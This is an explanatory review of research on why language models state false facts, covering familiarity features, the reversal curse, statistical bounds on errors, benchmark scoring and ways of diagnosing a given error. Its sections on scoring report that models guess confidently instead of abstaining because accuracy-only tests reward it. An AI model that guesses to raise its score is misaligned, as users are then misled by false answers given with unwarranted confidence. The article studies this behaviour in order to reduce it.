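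The features also seem to affect the last step of recall. The attention heads that extract attributes attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and boosting the unknown-name feature reduced the heads' attention even to known names.

The team had found the features with an autoencoder trained on the base model, which had not yet been post-trained to decline questions. Pretraining therefore appears to produce the signal, and post-training appears to connect it to refusals. But the signal reflects whether a name is familiar, and a name can be familiar to a model that lacks the fact the user wants.

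### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this case in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model with 30 million features and traced which features led to each answer.

Lindsey and colleagues began with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", but when it answered as an assistant, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unknown names strengthen these "can't answer" features. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress both the unknown-name and "can't answer" features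 and let the model answer.

| Question | Name | Fact | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Familiar | Available | "Basketball" |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Unfamiliar | Not available | Declined |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Unfamiliar | Not available | Declined |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Familiar | Not available | A well-known paper by other people |

Batson co-wrote the study, and Karpathy is a better-known AI researcher. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" features, less strongly than Jordan's did but enough to suppress the default refusal. The model then gave the title of a famous paper from his field, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". When the researchers strongly inhibited the "known answer" features, the model declined to answer.

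If this account is right, models should make false statements especially often about people whose names appear often in the training text but whose lives are not described there, such as the court reporter with 500 published articles. A namesake could cause the same problem. If the violinist Halina Borek is famous enough to make the name familiar, the model may no longer decline questions about the schoolteacher who shares it. Lindsey and colleagues did not test either prediction.

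When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model named seemingly random sports for Batkin, including chess, and invented a paper for Batson. Inhibiting those features when the model was asked about Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified". However, activating the unknown-name features failed to make the model decline to name Jordan's sport.

Lindsey and colleagues give no success rates for these interventions. They had to change the features far more than ordinary text does, and they acknowledge that the features capture only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The study therefore shows that the mechanism can operate in one model on one-sentence questions. It does not show what share of false statements the mechanism causes.

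The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a smaller version of the Batkin test, in which boosting Jordan's features on Batkin's name raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. This effect is different because it gives Batkin some of Jordan's attributes rather than making his name seem familiar.

### Does the signal control the answer?

A large enough change to a network's activations can alter its output through pathways that the network never normally uses. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the Gemma features at the strengths these features reach on ordinary text.

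They first confirmed the earlier results. Given one known and one unknown name, the known-name feature distinguished them correctly about 87% of the time, and the unknown-name feature about 75%. On 400 questions about unknown names, strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised the abstention rate from 33.0% to 79.0%.

Then they set the unknown-name feature to a high but natural value on 400 new questions. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A value beyond the natural range raised it by 12 points, compared with 46 points from the original steering, which also altered the tokens after the name.

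In another test, they paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known names. The model abstained on 41 more of the unknown-name questions. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown name to its known partner reproduced 12% of that difference, or about five questions. Copying the known-name feature's value in the same way reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. The method could detect such effects, because setting a previously identified refusal signal to a natural value raised refusals of instructions by 29 percentage points.

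A further test used games and other things with two names, one common and one rare, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the model's whole internal state at the name from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The state at the name therefore holds the information that raises accuracy, but this feature doesn't carry it.

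Che and Li also tried a broader signal, the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding this signal to questions about known names reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Other parts of the network may compensate when researchers remove the signal, but even so, the two models seem to rely on it differently.

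Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, reached a related conclusion by comparing directions, which are patterns of change across the numbers in a model's internal state. In Gemma 2 2B, they could perfectly separate questions about real things from questions about invented ones, but the direction they used to detect invented things was nearly perpendicular (83°) to the one that produces refusals. The gap was similar in all four models they compared (1 to 9 billion parameters) and was present before post-training.

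Adding one detection direction cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40% of 100 questions about invented things. Adding another, which detected invented things just as well, made the model invent more answers. The perfect separation may be partly due to easy examples, because names such as "Norlandia" look invented. But one attention head also distinguished obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly, which spelling would not explain.

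Other replications are mixed. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, independently found directions linked to inventing facts about unknown things, and changed the model's behaviour by steering with them. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a familiarity feature in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, but steering with it did not improve the model's decisions about when to decline. Removing 200 features raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero. The model was already wrong about most of these supposedly known names, so the test provides little evidence about facts the model could recall reliably.

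Researchers also disagree about what the internal signals measure. The subtitle of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) says that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used internal states to predict whether a model would answer correctly on PopQA, the test of popular and obscure subjects. For a Llama model, these predictions were 25 percentage points better than predictions from the text of the question. The model declined to answer 62.9% of the questions, so the signal might have reflected only its refusals, but the advantage was still 21 points when the researchers excluded those questions.

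The two findings are compatible. Answers about unfamiliar subjects are more often wrong, so a detector that picks up familiarity from a model's internal activations would separate many right answers from wrong ones. It would miss errors like the one about Karpathy, where the model recalls plenty about the person but not the fact in question.

The evidence that models carry a familiarity signal is strong, but there is weaker evidence for how they use it. That weaker evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, and open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Nearly all the prompts were single questions about a name, and the experiments don't show whether the same features could trigger a refusal partway through a long biography.

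### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also fail to recall a stored fact because the question reverses the order in which the model learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model then gave the exact answer.

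| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked the reverse question, who directed the film, the model gave Barrington's name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and other training settings did not help. Models could easily reverse the fact when the prompt contained it, so the problem lies in recalling the fact from the weights, not in the logic of reversing it.

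Next-token prediction explains most of this. Training on the sentence about Barrington adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the film from her name. It doesn't adjust them to predict her name from the film, because her name comes first in the sentence. In terms of the three steps, the model learns to add the film to Barrington's state but not to add Barrington to the film's state.

Results from models trained differently support this explanation. GLM, which learns to fill in blanks in a text, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got 0%, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023). *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that a diffusion language model, which does not have to write from left to right, avoided the failure with every amount of training data tried.

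Even these models may store a fact and its reverse separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) studied training in which the model restores hidden words. When the training never hid the first item in a sentence, accuracy on reversed questions was 0%. When the training did hide it, the model answered reversed questions, but its internal states for the two directions remained far apart.

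*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) counts a failure to reverse a statement only when the reversed statement follows from the original, as "B is A's child" follows from "A is B's parent". This excludes sentences like "Tom Cruise is an actor", which does not make "Tom Cruise" the right way to complete "An actor is".

Ordinary training text often states well-known facts in both orders, which should protect them from the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare. A fact that appears only a few times may appear in only one order.

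Berglund and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-4. When they asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the celebrity, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. Part of the gap might come from GPT-4 declining to answer, since her name is much less familiar than his and post-training may discourage answers about private people. But Llama models without post-training had a similar gap, so declining to answer can't explain all of it.

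The failure still exists in newer models but is much smaller. In Calderon and colleagues' test, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer stored facts when the question reversed the order of the Wikipedia text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original order and 74% in reverse. This nine-point gap is not directly comparable with GPT-4's, because the facts were different and Calderon and colleagues counted only facts the model had stored. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap shrank to two points.

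Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, the models could also answer these questions using only the direction they learned. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis as an option, the model can start from "Oasis" and recall the club. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model write down several bands and check each one.

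## Why training leaves a model guessing instead of abstaining

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance or a request for more context. Researchers have found internal signals in Gemma and Claude that a name is unfamiliar, but such a signal evidently does not guarantee that a model abstains.

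Kalai and colleagues give a two-part explanation of why models guess instead of abstaining. First, they give a short proof that pretraining produces errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the training text is perfect. Second, they argue that post-training could remove those errors by teaching the model to abstain, but most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. They support this argument about incentives with simple arithmetic and an experiment. The work appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

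### From judging sentences to writing them

The theorem links two tasks, writing valid sentences and judging whether a given sentence is valid. A model that does badly at the second must also do badly at the first, unless it departs from its training text in a particular way. The proof uses these definitions:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
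- p(x) is the probability of text x in the source of the training data. The theorem assumes error-free data, so p gives the texts in E a total probability of zero.
- p̂(x) is the probability that the trained model generates x. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

For the judging task, half of the test texts come from the training source and are valid. The other half come from E, with every false text equally likely. The model counts as accepting a text if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and as rejecting it otherwise. Its misjudgement rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of this test that it gets wrong. The theorem is:

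err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts that the model accepts, δ is the difference between p̂(T) and p(T), or how much more or less often the model writes such texts than the training source does. The proof has four steps:

1. Consider the false texts that the model accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
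2. Now consider the valid texts that the model rejects. If B is the set of all rejected texts, these valid ones make up half of p(B) in the judging test, so twice their share is p(B).
3. The model generates texts in B with a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can fall on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on false texts.
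4. Adding the false texts from steps 1 and 3 gives the inequality.

Suppose a model writes only sentences of the form "X was born on 3 May" about 1,000 people, who come up equally often. With 365 possible dates, |V| is 1,000, |E| is 364,000 and |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The training data included the birthdays of 800 people, and the model has memorised them. For the other 200, it gives every date the same probability, so each sentence about them has a probability of 1 in 365,000. That is just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the model rejects every date for these people, including the right one. The 200 wrongly rejected sentences make up 10% of the judging test. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.10 − 0.003, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

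### Why pretraining keeps the model calibrated

The model in this example could avoid all errors by writing only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has memorised. It would then write accepted texts 100% of the time, while the training source produces them 80% of the time. δ would then be 0.2, and the lower bound on the error rate would fall below zero.

Pretraining discourages this solution. It minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over text from the training source, and a model that never writes about the other 200 people gives true sentences about them a probability of zero, for which the penalty is infinite. More generally, Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor s and rescaling the total to 1. They show that δ is the size of the slope of the training loss at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training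 has not reached a minimum.

A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it. It also differs from calibration in the sense of accurate confidence. An assistant that replies "I don't know" about the 200 people no longer matches the frequencies in its training text, so its δ is large, but it may still estimate accurately how likely each of its answers is to be right. Kalai and colleagues can therefore say that a well-trained assistant "should be poorly calibrated" and also want it to abstain based on its confidence.

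Tests of real models provide indirect support. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured the model's confidence in options A to D, not how often it writes a given statement.

The theorem applies to any model that developers fit to the distribution of human text, whether or not the model writes one token at a time. Filling the training text with admissions of ignorance would not help, because the proof holds even when the text contains them.

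### What the singletons measure

For facts that follow no pattern, the theorem leads to a figure that one could in principle count. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already derived this figure for models that write without a prompt and never abstain. The *Nature* paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can abstain.

The figure relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample from a source, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training text appear exactly once. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A calibrated model writes about such people as often as the source does, and its dates for them are wrong 364 times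 in 365, so we can expect at least about 20% of its birthday statements to be wrong.

The proof uses the singletons only to estimate how many facts the model never saw, and it holds even if the model has memorised every fact it saw, including the singletons, and makes no errors about them. The unseen birthdays had no influence on training, so Kalai and colleagues treat them as if they were picked at random afterwards. The model then judges them correctly half the time on average. The bound doubles the misjudgement rate, and twice one half is one, so the minimum error rate includes the entire unseen share.

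The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr is the number of singletons divided by N, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, about half a percentage point. The third term matters more. With sr at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples, but 19% for a billion. This bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about 20%.

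The 20% figure is an illustration, and neither paper measures the share of singletons in a real training text. More text would not necessarily reduce that share. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers remove duplicates and that, in many large collections, the fraction of items appearing exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

When the share is close to zero, as it is for national capitals, the formula gives no minimum. Kalai and Vempala argued that the same should be true of references to publications, since even an uncited paper usually appears on several web pages. They concluded that there was no statistical reason for models to invent references, although models were doing so at the time. Queen and Zou later found that invented references have become rare, which fits this argument.

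Kalai and colleagues attribute the invented references described earlier to a second source of error, a model that represents some kind of information poorly. Their simplest example is an old type of model that sees only the last two words, so it can't tell whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". It gets such cases wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Better models fix these errors. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found the one D by spelling out the word, a method that can't reveal a person's birthday from their name.

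### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons and calibration affect false statements. They began with very simple models that choose each item based only on the previous one. Each model trained on 10,000 film records, which listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and the researchers varied how often records repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows the share of false records to be lower than the share of singletons because miscalibration also rose.

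They then trained two sizes each of the older language models T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again went with fewer false statements. To isolate the effect of calibration, they held singletons at about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, which made the model overconfident about them. In the smaller T5 model, false statements fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, but without the repetition it kept improving slowly.

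The 40% is a best case. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8% to 10%. The exact relationship also varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns treat the formula as a qualitative guide. The study supports the direction of the effect in small models, but its review was not independent, since the journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the reviewers.

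### Why guessing wins

Post-training can break the link between calibration and errors, because an assistant does not have to reproduce the frequencies of its training text. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote both papers, said in a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle reduce the error rate to zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to how tests score answers.

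Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability q of being right scores q points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever q is above zero. For the 1,000 obscure schoolteachers in the first section (q = 0.40), always naming the top city scores about 400 points despite the errors, while always abstaining scores zero.

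A penalty of L points for each wrong answer changes this. A guess now earns q − (1 − q)L on average, which is above zero when q(1 + L) > L. The model should therefore answer only if q is above the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold for answering (t) | Average score of a guess with q = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.40 |
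| 9 | 90% | −5.00 |

(The preprint's penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold is a slip.) Giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, since guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining when q is above t.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests that appeared on leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

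Results from two OpenAI models show how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 short questions of SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with a note that only correct answers would count. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Instruction | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
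| None | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| Only correct answers count | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| Only correct answers count | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many false statements. When the instruction encouraged guessing, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. Its extra guesses raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points.

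### Stating the score in the question

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, familiar from school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that the question should state the penalty. They call a question that states its scoring "open rubric" and one that doesn't "closed rubric". They also want developers to adapt the main tests in this way instead of adding further specialised tests of hallucination, which few leaderboards include.

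They tested whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces false statements. The method has a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and judge whether the answers agree. If they do, the model gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. In February 2026 the team tried this on four then-recent models. Each cell in the table gives the result without the method and then with it, as a percentage of 4,326 questions or as a net score (L = 1). The paper doesn't report the percentage of wrong answers, but it equals accuracy minus net score, to within about a point because of rounding.

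| Model | Correct, scoring not stated | Wrong, scoring not stated | Net score, scoring not stated | Correct, told to guess | Net score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

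With Gemini 3 Pro, the method removed about two-thirds of the false statements but cut accuracy from 71% to 61%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the question instead included an instruction to make a best guess, accuracy rose from 71% to 73%.

That rise came from giving the model a second attempt, not from abstaining. A model that must always answer can't abstain when its two answers disagree, so the team changed the method and had it pick the better of the two. In the third column of figures, the net score favoured the method for all four models even when the question included nothing about scoring. A penalty is therefore enough to make the method worthwhile for developers, whether or not it appears in the question.

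Even without the consistency method, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, because the models abstained more. But they still didn't abstain enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful method, but not how much of today's error rate they have caused. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring. There is some evidence that rewards matter in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

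### How far the assumptions hold

The judging test treats all false texts as equally likely, which suits birthdays but not birthplaces. In the first section's table, the model gives Radom, the true birthplace of the imaginary Halina Borek, a probability of 8%, so its actual error rate is 92%. If E contains 10,000 other places around the world, the model accepts Radom and correctly rejects nearly all the others, so the minimum error rate guaranteed by the theorem is almost zero. If E contains only the four other cities in the table, the guaranteed minimum is 55%. The general theorem's minimum is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate when some false answers are much more plausible than others.

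The singleton result also assumes that the right answer is random, with nothing in the question to hint at it. A model can often guess someone's nationality from their name, so its error rate for nationalities can be well below the share of people whose nationality it has never seen.

The theory also assumes that each fact has only one wording. In real text, "born on 3 May" and "celebrates her birthday on 3 May" state the same fact, and anyone counting singletons would have to count them as one. Kalai and colleagues expect multiple wordings to lead to more errors. A minimum error rate based on singletons also leaves out failures to recall a fact that the model saw many times in one wording, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

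Another simplification is that users ask about things in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold. The rates could also be lower, for example if users mostly ask about celebrities.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that "valid" in Kalai and Vempala's framework involves no notion of truth beyond the source of the documents. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. If the source contained the myth that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, repeating it would not count as a hallucination.

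Open rubrics state the penalty for a wrong answer, but people rarely do so when they ask a chatbot a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary, closed questions are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain when it sees a stated penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't, so a developer would still have to choose a default confidence threshold for answering. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking doesn't set a threshold. The right threshold also depends on the subject, since a wrong expansion of "PGGB" does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

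Search does not remove the incentive to guess. If a test counts only correct answers, a model that searches for a birthday and finds nothing still raises its expected score by guessing.

### Are false statements inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give a proof that seems to rule out any complete solution. They number all the models in some list and all possible questions, then choose a true answer to each question that differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the true answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all models up to that number, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

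The proof is valid, but its true answers are defined to contradict the models, so it does not concern facts that are already settled, such as a birthplace. Xu and colleagues do name real tasks that current models cannot do, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, a list that doubles in length each time n increases by one. Their definition also accepts only one output per question, so an abstention formally counts as a hallucination. In their discussion, they acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem does not cover models that draw on outside knowledge.

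The 2025 preprint argues that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". It describes a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never makes a false statement. This disproves the claim that every language model must make false statements, but the program would be of little use to most people. The preprint also cites proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Abstaining similarly reduces errors but leaves more questions unanswered.

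Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, also object to Xu and colleagues, but on the grounds that infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. A model that failed on every question longer than a million characters would fail on infinitely many, but hardly any user would notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a false answer can be as close to zero as one likes. This is compatible with the singleton bound, because the proof assumes plentiful data and the bound describes what happens when the data lack the fact.

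In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the argument about incentives. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has to continue the text and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. In their view, its probabilities reflect how often words occur together and cannot be used to decide when to abstain. They conclude that only an external check can eliminate hallucinations. They report that their own check, a "Licensing Oracle" that compares each claim with a structured database, prevented all false answers in their tests.

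The claim that models can't decide when to abstain conflicts with the SimpleQA results. With no mention of scoring, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions and got 43% of the rest right. When an instruction led it to answer nearly all the questions it had declined, only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so it had mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. "I don't know" is also a continuation of the text, and Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that abstention is a pattern a model can learn. Their oracle can verify only claims that its database covers, which makes the combined system resemble the preprint's database program.

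Their doubts about confidence are more convincing. The threshold rule works only if a model's estimate of q is roughly right, and the negative scores under the heavier penalties show that the four models in the experiment were overconfident. Better scoring rewards developers for correcting this but does not show them how. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between the two sides, arguing that basic limits and imperfect data guarantee some false statements and that scoring adds to them. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, since missing facts account for the model's uncertainty and the scoring rewards answering anyway.

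## Telling the causes apart in a given case

Missing facts and scoring that rewards guessing help explain why models answer when they should abstain, but not why a particular sentence is false. Suppose a chatbot writes that the teacher Halina Borek died in Gdańsk, but she died in Lublin. The model may never have learned where she died, or it may have used a fact about another Halina Borek. It may also have failed to recall a fact it had stored, or learned the false claim from its training text. The sentence looks the same in every case. A user can't inspect a commercial model's weights, but can ask more questions and count the answers.

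Before starting, the user needs the true answer from a reliable source and should check that no document in the model's input contained the error. The user should also turn search off and ask each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

### Ask the same question many times

Twenty answers are enough to show a pattern. If they name many different cities, the model probably lacks the fact. If most give the same wrong city, the training text probably contains something that favours that city, such as a namesake or a false report. The temperature must be well above zero, because otherwise the answers agree whatever the cause.

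In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used a short version of this test. They collected six answers to each quiz question from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. About 5% of questions fell in between. They then repeated the known questions, adding to the prompt either an instruction to be accurate or three examples with wrong answers. The models got 4% to 12% of these questions wrong with the instruction and 11% to 24% wrong with the examples. Llama 3.1 8B first correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful responses.

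The two groups also responded differently to a further instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text", which corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions but at most about 3% of those on unknown ones. The low rate on unknown questions is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because a model that has failed six times will probably fail a seventh time whatever the reason. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the models' internal states instead of the prompt. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known quiz questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones, a smaller difference but in the same direction.

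Even a long run of wrong answers doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a classifier to judge from the models' internal states whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in the 1,000 samples.

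Agreement also doesn't prove that the model lacks the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) examined only errors on facts the models knew. In 10% to 40% of these errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. All the models were open and had at most 27 billion parameters.

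A single right answer in twenty samples may be luck. In the first section's table, the model gave the true birthplace a probability of 8%, although it had not learned the birthplace. Over twenty samples, it would have an 81% chance of naming that city at least once (1 − 0.92²⁰).

### Reword the question and reverse it

If the model repeatedly gives the right answer to a reworded question, it has stored the fact but failed to recall it when asked the original question. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings were enough, because using more changed their classifications little. None should contain a hint.

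Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and found that 62% of wrong answers were recoverable, meaning that at least one change of wording, instruction or sampling settings produced the right answer. Another 36% stayed wrong, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty. The 62% probably includes many lucky guesses, because only 13% to 17% of the 30 rewordings of a typical recoverable question produced a right answer. Repeating a successful wording several times can help show whether its right answer was luck.

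One of the rewordings should invite the model to answer "I don't know". When Kim and colleagues added this invitation, the share of errors that stayed wrong without any sign of doubt fell from 36% to 4%, while the recoverable share hardly changed. Frequent abstention therefore suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. A single abstention is weak evidence of this, although Kim and colleagues' classification required only one.

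Even the layout of a question can affect whether a model answers it correctly. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried four layouts, for example with "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". Depending on the model, 18 to 45 of 500 questions got a correct answer in one layout and a wrong answer in another. When they copied the model's internal state from the successful layout into the failing one, the first token of the answer became correct in 56% to 89% of cases. When they copied a state from a different question, this happened in at most 12% of cases.

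In their main experiment, the researchers looked for the right answer inside the model when its output was wrong. They used three methods to decode the middle layers, and counted an answer as readable if its first token scored higher than those of up to eight other answers of the same type. Any one method found the right answer in 23% to 43% of failures, but all three agreed in only 10% to 16%. A control method trained on random labels flagged 10% to 15%, so chance accounts for part of what a single method finds. The eight main models had at most 8 billion parameters. The results concern only the first token. When the researchers forced it to be right, the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of the failures. The revised paper corrects a calculation error in an earlier version and withdraws one of that version's conclusions.

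Letting the model reason before it answers is another useful variation, because it improved recall in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

The user can reverse the question by starting from the true answer and asking which teacher from Radom died in Lublin. A correct reply is evidence that the model has stored the fact, but a wrong one is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because models often fail on reversed questions about facts they can state in the usual order. Reversing the false statement, by asking which Halina Borek died in Gdańsk, can be more informative. If the model describes a violinist, she may be the source of the error, but the user must check that she exists, since the question assumes there is such a person and can lead the model to invent one.

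### Add details that single out the person

The next test is to add the person's profession, birthplace or employer to the question. If the answers change from the false city to the true one, the model had confused the person with a namesake. If they change from one false city to many, the model probably gave the namesake's city because it had not learned the right one. If the false city remains, the model may have learned a false claim about the right person.

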